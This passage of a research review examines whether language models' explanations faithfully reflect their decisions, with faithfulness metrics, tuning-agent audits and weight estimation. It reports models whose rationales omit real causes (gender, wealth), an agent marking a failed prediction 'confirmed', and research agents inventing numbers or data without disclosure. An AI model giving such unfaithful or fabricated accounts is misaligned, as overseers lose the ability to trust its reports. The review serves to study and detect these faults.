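| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Decision stays the same | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If *a* and *b* are the two counts in the top row and *c* and *d* those in the row below,

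φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here the correlation is (14 × 56 − 6 × 24) / √(20 × 80 × 38 × 62), or 640/1,942, which is about 0.33. A value of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the changes that mattered, and 0 would mean that the mentions are unrelated to what mattered. The estimate is rough because there are only 100 changes, and a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.49.

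The simple count uses only the top row and gives 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. Suppose another model mentions 90 per cent of changes, whether or not they altered its decision. It mentions 18 of the 20 that did and 72 of the 80 that didn't, so its count is higher, at 90 per cent, but its φ is lower, at 0. A model that mentions every change gets a perfect count, but its φ is undefined because its mentions never vary. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model whose mentions are unrelated to its decisions can get a perfect count, but its expected φ is no higher than zero.

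φ has faults of its own, which Siegel and colleagues also work out. It depends on how often the changes alter the decision, and that is mostly the researcher's doing. If the rates of mention stay at 70 and 30 per cent but only 20 changes in 1,000 alter the decision, φ drops from 0.33 to 0.12. Such rarity is realistic. On one of the three datasets, only 1.4 per cent of the random insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B.

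It also tends to give shorter explanations higher scores when most changes have no effect. Suppose the model in the table writes shorter explanations that mention 8 of the 20 effective changes and 4 of the 80 ineffective ones. Its φ rises to 0.43, although the explanations now leave out 12 of the 20 effective changes. Siegel and colleagues saw the same effect when they asked Qwen2.5-72B to be concise.

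To fix this, they ask for explanations of several lengths and plot how often the explanations mention ineffective changes (horizontal axis) against how often they mention effective ones (vertical axis). The score, called F-AUROC, is the area under the line through the best points. It is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect, and it does not depend on how many of the changes altered the decision. In the example, the longer explanations would score 0.70 alone, the shorter ones about 0.68, and the two together 0.74.

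Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, making 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. The open models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models were more faithful, and every measure rose with a model's accuracy on the task. φ agreed closely with an older correlation test that requires the model's internal probabilities (R² = 0.92), but the simple count barely agreed with it (R² = 0.09).

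Large models still fail on individual cases. Given a description of an older man sweeping the ground near someone entering a building, Qwen2.5-72B assigned a probability of 99.8 per cent to the answer that the text left open whether he was outdoors. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8 per cent to the answer that he was outdoors. It explained that he was sweeping the ground, a detail that was also in the original text.

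The trend with model size is harder to apply to tuning. On common-sense questions, the reason a person would find convincing is usually also the reason that leads an accurate model to its answer. A better model may therefore score higher because it decides more sensibly, without being better at describing its decisions. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In tuning, the convincing reason is a measurement, but the real one may be a prior, so the two can easily differ.

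### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation should also let a reader predict what the model would do in related cases. If a model says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", the reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this called counterfactual simulatability. In one case, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was factually accurate, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to answer yes.

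Chen and colleagues had language models write roughly ten related questions for each explanation. Human annotators then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers dropped the roughly four in ten questions for which it implied none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the annotators' inference matched the model's actual answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions. Measuring generality guards against explanations that are precise only because they apply to near copies of the original question.

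On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 per cent and GPT-3.5's about 77 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Chen and colleagues also asked people how convincing the explanations were, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). The raters agreed with each other much more (0.39), so disagreement about what is convincing doesn't explain the result. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's position that human judgements of quality can't measure faithfulness.

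Precision has a gap, though, because readers may guess the model's answer correctly without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, close it by asking for two predictions, one before and one after the predictor sees the explanation. (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases.) Their score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

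gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 78 per cent, the gain is 8/30, or about 0.27.

The tasks Mayne and colleagues use are closer to tuning than word insertion is, because most of the decisions rest on a row of recorded values. For example, a model might predict heart disease from a patient's age, blood pressure and test results. The related cases are real rows from the same dataset that differ in one or two features. Mayne and colleagues chose these because random insertions often produce text that no one would write, and changing one feature at a time misses how features combine.

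The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five language models served as predictors, at least three of which were also among the 18. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a gain of 0.11 to 0.37). A model's own explanation helped more than one written for the same answer by another model, even a stronger one. The explanations therefore seem to contain information about the model that another model can't work out from the answer alone.

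Between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between size and faithfulness among commercial models, although faithfulness rose steadily with size in the Qwen family. Siegel and colleagues' result was more encouraging, but they measured whether a model names the word that changed its answer. A model can do that without giving a rule that predicts its next answer, which is what Mayne and colleagues measured.

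The choice of test cases also affects the result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped both people and language models predict answers, but the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers built the new questions. For tuning, the relevant cases are histories that could plausibly arise in the model's next few trials.

### The effect of a whole concept

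People explain decisions by factors such as age or experience, which can be worded in many ways, so inserting a single word is a crude way to test them. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change a whole concept at once. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job 100 times and chose the woman in 74 per cent of trials. Its explanations often cited traits and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, in 70 per cent of trials it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman.

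Their method compares two numbers for each concept. The causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's answers after the concept changes and its answers before. For the nursing example, that is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. For gender, this share is 0. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across all its concepts.

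Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell.

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0.00 |

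GPT-4o's explanation for its answer was that what the men were doing was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often picked the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model decline to judge people by social status, and that its explanation hid this. The plain correlation between the columns is −0.50, but the reported score is −0.34 because their statistical model shares information between questions and pulls extreme scores towards the average.

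Over 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The 90 per cent intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the first set, 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so these scores don't establish that older models explain themselves more faithfully. The results on individual questions are more useful than the ranking. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept did, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.

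A tuning prompt also contains concepts that matter more than single numbers do, such as the shape of a training curve, the list of crashed runs or the description of the system. Changing one while holding the others fixed can be difficult. For example, a final score has to match the curve that leads to it. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. Their method's score also doesn't measure whether a model states the *size* of an influence correctly. Checking that requires estimating attribute weights.

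### Consistent outputs and inner causes

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare only outputs, so they can show only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because different parts of the network may produce the answer and the explanation, and training can make the two agree without either depending on the other. They ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks and got widely different results, which would be surprising if the tests all measured one property.

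Their own measure, CC-SHAP, examines the model's use of its input more closely by comparing how much each piece of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It estimates each piece's contribution by hiding different combinations of the other pieces and measuring how the probability of the answer or explanation changes. They class this as a measure of consistency too, and regard a true test of faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

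Mayne and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do. An engineer who wants to leave a tuner running for 100 trials needs to know how it will respond to new measurements, whichever parts of the network produce the response. The reply is convincing for that purpose if the test cases resemble the later ones. A statement such as "I lowered the setting because the error rose" is also a claim about an input and an output, so changing the input tests it directly.

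The objection still holds for claims about method. If a model writes "I fitted a parabola and took its lowest point", its proposals may match the parabola on every test without the model having fitted one. Being able to predict the model's behaviour from its explanation doesn't show that the explanation is true either, since Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted words shows that people can learn to use an explanation that has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

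A more practical worry is whether the tests themselves work. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) checks this by giving two copies of a model different false facts, for example that Berlin is the capital of France and that London is. When asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "no, because Berlin is" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher.

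All seven measures tested, including word insertion, a version of simulatability and CC-SHAP, often did no better than chance. Graded scores worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, which can give both explanations the same mark, and this comparison counts a tie as a failure. The main experiments used two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters and explanations that the researchers wrote or generated for them, so they don't show how the measures perform on current models. The results are still a good reason not to trust a verdict on any single explanation.

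### A protocol for tuning rationales

The following procedure is based on these methods but is not a published test. It reuses the invented four-trial table, in which the error was lowest (0.41) at a setting of 0.4 and rose to 0.58 at 0.8. Suppose the model proposed a setting of 0.42 and wrote, "the error turned upward between 0.4 and 0.8, so I stay close to 0.4."

1. Save the exact prompt and run it 20 times. The spread of the proposals shows how much the choice varies when nothing has changed.
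2. Change the cited measurement enough to make the stated reason false. Here the error at 0.8 could go from 0.58 to 0.30, which is far more than the noise but still a believable result. Update everything in the prompt that depends on it, such as the training curve and the best result so far.
3. Run the altered prompt 20 times in new conversations, so that the model can't see its earlier rationale. Collect the new proposals with their rationales.
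4. Run two controls. In one, change a measurement that the rationale didn't cite. In the other, write the cited number in a different notation, as Chan and Mora Jimenez did.
5. Record whether the proposals moved further than the usual spread, and whether the new rationales give the altered result as a reason.

The test requires only calls to the model, with no training runs. It is narrower than the permuted-feedback test, which reassigns many scores at once and doesn't need a rationale. The results fall into four groups.

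| | New rationale gives the altered result as a reason | New rationale doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changes | Evidence that the reason is faithful | The rationale omits a real influence |
| Choice stays the same | The reason may be a justification for a fixed choice | The original reason is doubtful |

If the model now proposes 0.8 or more and writes that the error fell all the way to 0.8, its stated reason passes the test. The choice has to move in the direction the reason implies. A move to 0.2 would show that the measurement affects the choice, but it would contradict the stated reason.

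The proposals might instead move to 1.2, with the stated reason that "larger settings usually train faster". In that case, the altered score would have changed the decision but been left out of the explanation, as happened with the blue suit.

The result is harder to interpret if the model still proposes 0.42 but writes, "the error of 0.30 at 0.8 looks like an outlier, so I stay near 0.4." The model may propose about 0.4 whatever the scores are and adapt its justification to fit them. But distrust of an outlier can also be a sound reason, so one such case is weak evidence of this. The checker can try several other believable errors at 0.8, or add a repeat run that confirms the 0.30. If the model stays near 0.4 every time and gives a new reason each time, a fixed preference is the better explanation.

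Finally, the model may stay at 0.42 and write that "networks of this kind usually train well near 0.4". This new rationale could be entirely faithful, but it casts doubt on the old one. An unchanged decision would be inconclusive in Atanasova and colleagues' test, because that test inserts words that nobody had claimed were important. Here the model had named the measurement as its reason, so the lack of any effect is informative.

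If a model's choice doesn't change, the checker must rule out the innocent explanation that other evidence in the prompt supports the same choice. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem in an agent that sends emails. The agent uses the right address when a current directory entry supplies it, but if that entry is missing, the agent may use an outdated address from elsewhere in the prompt. Similarly, a tuning prompt might contain an old note that "values above 0.5 hurt", which could keep the model's choice near 0.4 after the score at 0.8 has changed. Rerunning the altered prompt without the note would show whether the note was responsible.

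Liao and colleagues also used 450 tasks to test the effect of a label that marked a statement's source as trusted or untrusted, keeping the statement's wording and position fixed. Changing the label changed what the agents did in 5.4 per cent of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct action, compared with 1.7 per cent when the statement supported it. A tuning test could use the same design to check a rationale that dismisses a result because it came from a single run, by keeping the score fixed and changing only the number of runs behind it.

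The checker can also test for sufficiency by giving the model only the two trials that its rationale cites. If "the error turned upward between 0.4 and 0.8" was the whole reason, the model should still propose a value near 0.4.

After many decisions, the results fill a table like the one for φ, showing how often the proposal moved when a cited measurement was changed and how often it moved when an uncited one was changed. Several changes to the same prompt aren't independent, so the uncertainty should be calculated from the number of separate decisions. Counting large moves separately from small adjustments also makes sense, since faithfulness may differ between them.

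## Are the reasons given for parameter changes supported by the measurements?

A tuner that writes a reason for every change leaves a record that other people can check. Some researchers argue that this record makes automated tuning accountable, but very few have checked the reasons. In the most detailed audit of a tuning agent, experts found that 45 of 60 explanations agreed with the evidence.

### The case for written rationales

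Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues argue most fully for such records in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026). They calibrated a simulation of anal cancer that health economists use to compare screening programmes. For each of ten age groups, the tuner sets the probability that a precancerous lesion will clear up within a year. The goal is for the simulated number of cancers at each age to match the observed number.

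An open model with 27 billion parameters reads the errors for each age group, writes one to four sentences of reasoning and proposes ten new values. Its median error after 16 simulations was about 27 times lower than that of BAxUS after 110 simulations. BAxUS is a form of Bayesian optimisation for problems with many parameters. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers required that the probabilities never rise with age.

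Each log entry records the rationale with the proposed values, the simulated results and the errors. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues argue that this lets a reviewer find any proposal whose reason conflicts with the errors. If a calibration fails, the log may show whether the model misread the errors, had trouble meeting a constraint or kept moving back and forth. Analysts could also submit the log when they have to justify their modelling choices to the agencies that decide which treatments to fund. A classical optimiser doesn't explain its choices in clinical terms. The harness limits the damage from a bad rationale because it runs the simulations itself and rejects proposals that break the constraint.

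This is a reasonable argument, and checking 15 short passages against 15 tables wouldn't take long. But Gómez-Guillén and colleagues don't report doing so. The excerpts they print from two runs are detailed enough to test a few of the rationales.

In the run without the constraint, the model wrote before its second proposal that the simulation overestimated cancer by about 10 to 19 per cent, which matches the table (9.6 to 19.5 per cent). The model then raised the probabilities of clearing up, which was the right direction, but raised them more for older groups, from 0.25 to 0.33 for the oldest and only to 0.28 for the youngest. Its stated reasons were that older groups had larger absolute errors and were more sensitive to the setting.

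Neither reason supports the larger change. The absolute errors were larger mainly because cancer is more common at older ages, and the relative error was almost the same, 17 to 20 per cent, for every group from age 45 up. A more sensitive group also needs a smaller change. In the next simulation, the result was 3.7 per cent too high at ages 45 to 49 and 7.5 per cent too low at ages 75 to 79. By the final round, the model had returned most of the probabilities to about 0.30.

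The run with the constraint also began with nearly equal relative errors at all ages, underestimates of 23 to 25 per cent. This time the model lowered the probabilities most for the older groups, "to better capture the rising target incidence curve", although the constraint allowed an equal change at every age. The next result was almost exactly right at ages 40 to 44 and 32.8 per cent too high at ages 75 to 79.

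The model recovered quickly in both runs because the next table showed the mistake. Someone reading the log for clinical lessons would have more trouble, because the model confidently justified opposite adjustments for older patients in its two rationales. Two excerpts can't show how common such mistakes are.

### Predicting before measuring

Luo and colleagues provide better evidence, because APEC, their tuner for mixed-integer solvers, must make a prediction before each run. The agent names the configuration it starts from and the change it wants to make, then predicts how particular fields in the log profile will change. In its next rationale, it labels that prediction "confirmed", "refuted" or "unexplained". "Unexplained" means that the solving time changed by more than noise but the agent couldn't trace this to the fields it had named.

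Committing first matters more with a profile than with a single score, because at least one of the profile's 126 fields will almost always have changed in a way that fits a plausible explanation.

Luo and colleagues counted the verdicts in 358 tuning sessions whose instructions asked for verdicts. In these sessions, 2,684 trials were followed by a rationale that could contain a verdict, and 2,505 of those trials had a clear label.

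| Agent's verdict | Trials | Share of clear labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 750 | 30% |
| Refuted | 1,582 | 63% |
| Unexplained | 173 | 7% |

Most of the other 179 had no label, and a few had conflicting ones.

The agent rejected its own predictions about twice as often as it confirmed them, and this was roughly true of all six groups of problems. It clearly wasn't approving everything it had written, but most of its reasons for trying a change turned out to be at least partly wrong. Good engineers also test ideas that fail, and Luo and colleagues give no comparable rate for human experts, so these failures don't show that the search was poor. However, anyone who uses the rationales as advice about the solver, without the verdicts, will get more wrong predictions than right ones.

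The labels are the agent's own judgements, and "confirmed" sometimes applies to only part of a prediction. The count also leaves out the last trial of every session, because no rationale follows it.

An unexplained gain can end up in the final configuration because the harness selects by measured performance, whatever the agent wrote. In these sessions, the harness chose non-default settings 274 times. In 56 of those cases (20 per cent), the chain of changes leading to the final configuration included a gain that the agent had labelled unexplained. In another 52, the verdicts were too incomplete to tell. Keeping a faster configuration without understanding why it is faster is sensible if speed is the only aim, and engineers can at least see from the label that they shouldn't draw a lesson from the gain.

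### The expert review

Luo and colleagues then chose ten verdicts from each of the six groups, giving 60 verdicts from 47 problems. They chose them by a fixed scrambling of the trial identifiers, so they couldn't favour successful runs. Experts compared each prediction, verdict and explanation with the actual change, the profiles and the raw logs.

They judged 45 explanations supported, nine contradicted and six insufficient. An explanation was contradicted if an important claim in it conflicted with the evidence, and insufficient if it named a cause that the comparison couldn't establish, for example if it attributed the combined effect of several settings to one of them. "Supported" means only that the verdict followed from the logs, and Luo and colleagues say that this doesn't prove anything about mechanisms inside the solver.

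They also warn against reading 45 out of 60 as a general rate of 75 per cent. Each group supplied ten verdicts regardless of size, so the largest, with 30 per cent of the labels, made up only a sixth of the sample. Some problems appear more than once. Even a simple random sample of 60 would give a 95 per cent interval from about 63 to 84 per cent. The audit covers one solver and one language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

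The paper doesn't report results separately for confirmed and refuted verdicts. Separating them would have been useful because a wrong "refuted" may lead the agent to drop a good idea, while a wrong "confirmed" leads it to build on a false one.

### A good explanation and a bad one

The problem anonymous_33, on which the agent separated root cuts from tree cuts, shows how predictions can help. (The audit excluded its session because it didn't use the verdict instructions.) After finding that tree cuts alone solved the problem in 60.5 seconds, the agent saw that the solver did most of its work after finding its last improved solution. The agent predicted that stronger heuristics would find good solutions earlier and so shorten the search.

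The prediction was wrong. The time per node rose to 12.0 milliseconds, and the harness stopped the run at about 121 seconds. The agent concluded that the heuristics were taking the time and predicted that a lighter setting would reduce the time per node. The time per node fell to 0.35 milliseconds and the solving time to 36.8 seconds. The agent then tried the levels on either side, and both were slower.

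These trials support the choice of the lighter level well, but they support the stated mechanism less directly because this solver doesn't log the time it spends on heuristics. SMAC reached 44.7 seconds on the same problem by switching off cuts, preliminary simplification and a time-consuming branching method together, so its result doesn't show which change helped.

In an example from the audit, the agent predicted that a parameter change would reduce the time per node on a problem called neos-1200887. The run was faster, and the agent recorded "confirmed". But the time per node had risen from 0.338 to 0.784 milliseconds. The run was faster because the solver processed fewer nodes.

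The time for the tree search is the number of nodes multiplied by the average time per node. On neos-1200887, each node took 2.3 times as long, so the solver had to process less than 43 per cent as many nodes for the search time to fall. On another problem, mcsched, weaker cuts increased the number of nodes from 3,625 to 12,702 but reduced the time per node from 12.8 to 1.77 milliseconds, and the solving time fell from 47.9 to 23.0 seconds. A shorter time per node explains the result for mcsched but not for neos-1200887, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the total time alone.

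The agent seems to have graded its prediction by whether the run got faster. The harness already calculates the predicted field, so a line of code could have caught the mistake. Code would help less with the six insufficient explanations, where the numbers may be right and the fault is in the comparison.

In another contradicted explanation, the agent had the right numbers but misjudged which was better. It called a lower bound of −30,116 worse than one of −30,174. A higher lower bound is better when the solver is minimising, so −30,116 was the improvement.

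### Does citing a measurement show that the model used it?

Expert review is slow, so some researchers instead measure whether a rationale refers to the evidence at all. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), on agents that tune programs for checking logical formulas, reports that 64.3 per cent of the hypotheses in the agents' records draw on earlier measurements. According to these records, the agents based part of their search on results, but the percentage doesn't measure how many of those hypotheses were correct.

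*OPTIMAS* (Zaeed, Islam and Indic, 2026) takes this approach further. Its system gives a language model the code of a program for graphics processors and a summary of what slows the program down. The summary can include the lines where instructions stall, the hardware counters most closely related to running time, and an analysis of whether calculation or memory limits the program's speed. The model then rewrites the code, and the prompt requires it to cite the evidence for each edit. These justifications have the same form as those for parameter changes, although the model is rewriting code rather than choosing a number.

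Zaeed and colleagues define three measures of how well the edits match the evidence. Evidence coverage is the share of edits whose justification or location mentions at least one item from the summary. Localisation agreement is the share of edits made at or near the lines that the profiler identified as slow. Directional consistency is the share of edited functions whose measurements then changed as the diagnosis implied, such as memory stalls falling after an edit meant to reduce them.

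| Model | Evidence coverage | Localisation agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.2% | 80% |

Coverage is easy to score, but a model can satisfy it by mentioning a single figure, even if it misread the figure or the figure has nothing to do with the edit. Since the prompt requires citations, the score partly measures how well a model follows instructions. It is also a poor measure of the quality of the edits. On the four simplest functions, Llama's edits cut the running time by 47 to 63 per cent and GPT-5's by 30 to 40 per cent, although Llama cited the evidence far less often.

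The experiments that varied the evidence are more informative. On a function called Accuracy, GPT-5 cut the running time by about 78 per cent whether it saw only the stalls, only the counters or only the analysis of limits. All three sources may have pointed to the same problem, or GPT-5 may have made a standard improvement each time and cited whatever evidence it had.

The evidence seems to have mattered more for another function, Sobol. GPT-5 made it 41.6 per cent faster with the stall data, but 4.5 per cent slower with only the counters. Zaeed and colleagues also report that the models produced no valid optimisation from the code alone. The diagnostics therefore seem to help overall, but the fact that a model cites one doesn't show that it affected the edit.

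Directional consistency would be the most useful of the three measures, because it tests a justification against later measurements. Zaeed and colleagues don't report a rate for it. They re-profiled one function, Accuracy, after an edit that lets the compiler reorder memory accesses. The processor had more work ready to run in each cycle (0.40 units, up from 0.16), as the diagnosis implied. The stall count they quote for one line also halved, from 45,387 to 22,642, but it counts general waiting, and they had named two other kinds of stall as a reason for the edit.

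### Audits of research agents

Researchers can check agents that run whole research projects in a similar way, by comparing the claims in their papers with the experiment logs. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested an early system of this kind and found wrong or invented numbers in four of its seven manuscripts. Some of the errors concerned hyperparameters. In one manuscript, the system claimed to have made an algorithm more energy-efficient, partly by citing a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen.

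Finding such faults can take a lot of work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports that evaluators spent hours tracing an energy-efficiency claim by the same system through code and logs, which was close to the effort of doing the research. Even a complete log, which makes a claim checkable in principle, doesn't make the check quick. The rationales in the cancer calibration are easier to check because each sits beside a short table of errors.

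*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured "claim drift", the share of accepted claims with an unresolved mismatch with the sources, code or experiments they cite. The rate for the paper's own system was between 3.6 and 16.7 per cent, depending on the task and the type of evidence. Three other systems had higher rates in every comparison. But the measure combines false claims with claims that nobody can verify, and the unverifiable claims accounted for most of the difference between the systems. The paper's system mainly kept better records, which doesn't necessarily mean that it made fewer false claims.

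*Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing papers written by agents, uses separate labels for claims that the results contradict and claims whose check was blocked.

None of these checks can be done by reading the rationale alone. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an automated reviewer that sees only a manuscript couldn't tell if every component test in it were made up. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that two research systems sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data they were given, without saying so in their papers. It recommends that journals require and audit the logs and code.

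### Four kinds of unsupported justification

The faults in these studies fall into four groups, and a checker needs different records to find each one.

| Fault | Example | Needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The data contradict the reason | "Nodes are cheaper", when the time per node more than doubled | The named measurement from both runs |
| The reason claims more than the comparison can show | Crediting one setting after several changed together | A full list of changes and an estimate of the noise |
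| The reason doesn't match the action | Describing an edit that isn't in the code | The submitted configuration or code |
| The cited measurement doesn't exist | Giving a number of cuts when the solver doesn't log cuts | A list of everything the harness recorded |

A program can usually find invented measurements by checking each cited number against the record. *ARIS* (2026), a system for automated research, calls them "phantom results" and looks for them by comparing claimed numbers with the output files. The pilot version of APEC and the early OPRO experiments both produced invented measurements.

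Mismatches between words and actions are also fairly easy to find. For every 14.5 edits Gemini made, it described an average of one that was missing from the code, while GPT-5 and Llama described no missing edits. OPRO's models wrote that they would give a new pair of values and then repeated an old one. The mismatch in the cancer calibration is subtler. The model wrote that older groups were more sensitive and then gave them the largest change. No single number is wrong, so the checker has to work out what the stated reason implies about the size of the change.

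Overclaiming is the hardest fault to detect automatically, because every number in the rationale can be correct. The checklist in *RIDAR* (2026), a tool for monitoring research agents, includes a check for whether each causal explanation rests on an experiment that isolates the cause. Many tuning rationales will fail this check, because agents often change several settings together to save trials. A rationale can still pass if it makes a weaker claim, such as "this combination was faster in one run".

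A record can also mislead if the agent explains its successes accurately but leaves out the runs that failed. *RIDAR* therefore checks separately that unfavourable results appear in the conclusions. The verdicts in APEC also help prevent such omissions, because the agent has to comment on failed predictions too.

### Why a supported reason may not be the real one

The experts who reviewed APEC checked the explanations against the solver's behaviour, but didn't test why the agent had chosen each change. On anonymous_33, the agent tried a different algorithm for the subproblems, then cuts, branching and heuristics. An experienced user might try the same list on many slow problems. The agent could have learned such a list in training and found a figure in the log to justify each item. Its explanations would still pass the audit if the figures were correct.

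Luo and colleagues tested a version of APEC that had the same log profiles but no instructions for diagnosing problems and checking hypotheses. This reduced version made the solver 1.68 times as fast as the default, compared with 1.80 times for the full system. The full system chose the clearly faster configuration on 79 problems and the reduced version on 68. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the removed instructions improve the tuning, and it doesn't test whether the written hypotheses determine the choices.

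The reverse is possible on neos-1200887, where the agent may really have treated the nodes as cheaper and chosen its next change accordingly.

A counterfactual test could check this by changing the time per node in the saved profile and asking the model for the next proposal again. None of these tuning studies reports such a test.

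## Can models say how much each factor weighed in their decisions?

A rationale often lists several factors without indicating how much each one mattered. Suppose a model writes, "I lower the learning rate because the loss was unstable and the run was slow." If instability accounts for nearly all of the choice, speeding up the run won't change the model's next proposal. An engineer who wants to predict the model's proposals needs to know each factor's weight as well as the list of factors.

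### How well people report their own reasons

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. In Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, people had to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold both at once. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning.

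Maier first showed some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of them said this hint had helped them and denied that the later hint, the moving cord, had played any part.

In another experiment, people took a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks. The experimenter told them the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, which are also common reactions to shocks. These people tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks for these symptoms. But only 3 of 12 said they had attributed the symptoms to the pill. A typical explanation was that building radios as a teenager might have made the person used to shocks.

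Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by using general beliefs about what causes what to pick a plausible cause. Such explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, so a correct explanation isn't evidence that a person observed their own thinking. The same applies when a model tuning hyperparameters writes "I lowered the learning rate because the loss rose". A model with no information about its own decision could guess that reason, as any engineer would. A stricter test needs decisions whose real causes an outsider wouldn't guess.

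Nisbett and Wilson also cite research, reviewed by Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1971, on how accurately people report the weights they give to different factors. Researchers usually collect many judgements, estimate the weights from them by regression, and compare these with the weights people say they use. In *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979), regression weights reproduced people's judgements better than their stated weights did. Some of that advantage may arise because regression weights, unlike stated weights, are fitted to the judgements. For people whose stated policy amounted to adding up the factors, the two sets of weights predicted very similar judgements.

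### Estimating weights from choices

The same comparison works for a language model. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two candidate configurations, A and B, that differ in four ways. For each factor *i*, the researcher calculates the difference between A and B as a fraction of the factor's whole range:

*d*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Logistic regression then finds the weights *w*ᵢ that best fit the model's choices under the formula

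P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄))

A positive weight means the model prefers more of that factor, and a weight near zero means the factor hardly affects its choices. The researcher separately asks the model to state its weights. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Factor | Weight estimated from choices | Weight the model states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
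| Training speed | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Memory use | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Closeness to the best configuration so far | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The correlation between the columns is 0.6525/√(1.1475 × 0.6075), or about 0.78, even though the model overstates the weight of training speed sixfold and calls it the most important factor when it is the least important.

This error can reverse a prediction. Suppose A is more accurate than B by half the range and slower by 0.8 of the range, and the two are otherwise equal. The estimated weights give a sum of 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37, so the model picks A about 59 per cent of the time. The stated weights give 0.25 − 0.48 = −0.23, so the model would pick A 44 per cent of the time.

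Most of the 0.78 correlation comes from memory use, which the model correctly gives a negative weight. Across the other three factors, the correlation is only 0.04. Doubling every stated weight would also leave the correlation unchanged. This makes it easy to compare a model's weights, reported from −100 to 100, with regression weights in other units, but the correlation can't show whether the model exaggerates all the weights.

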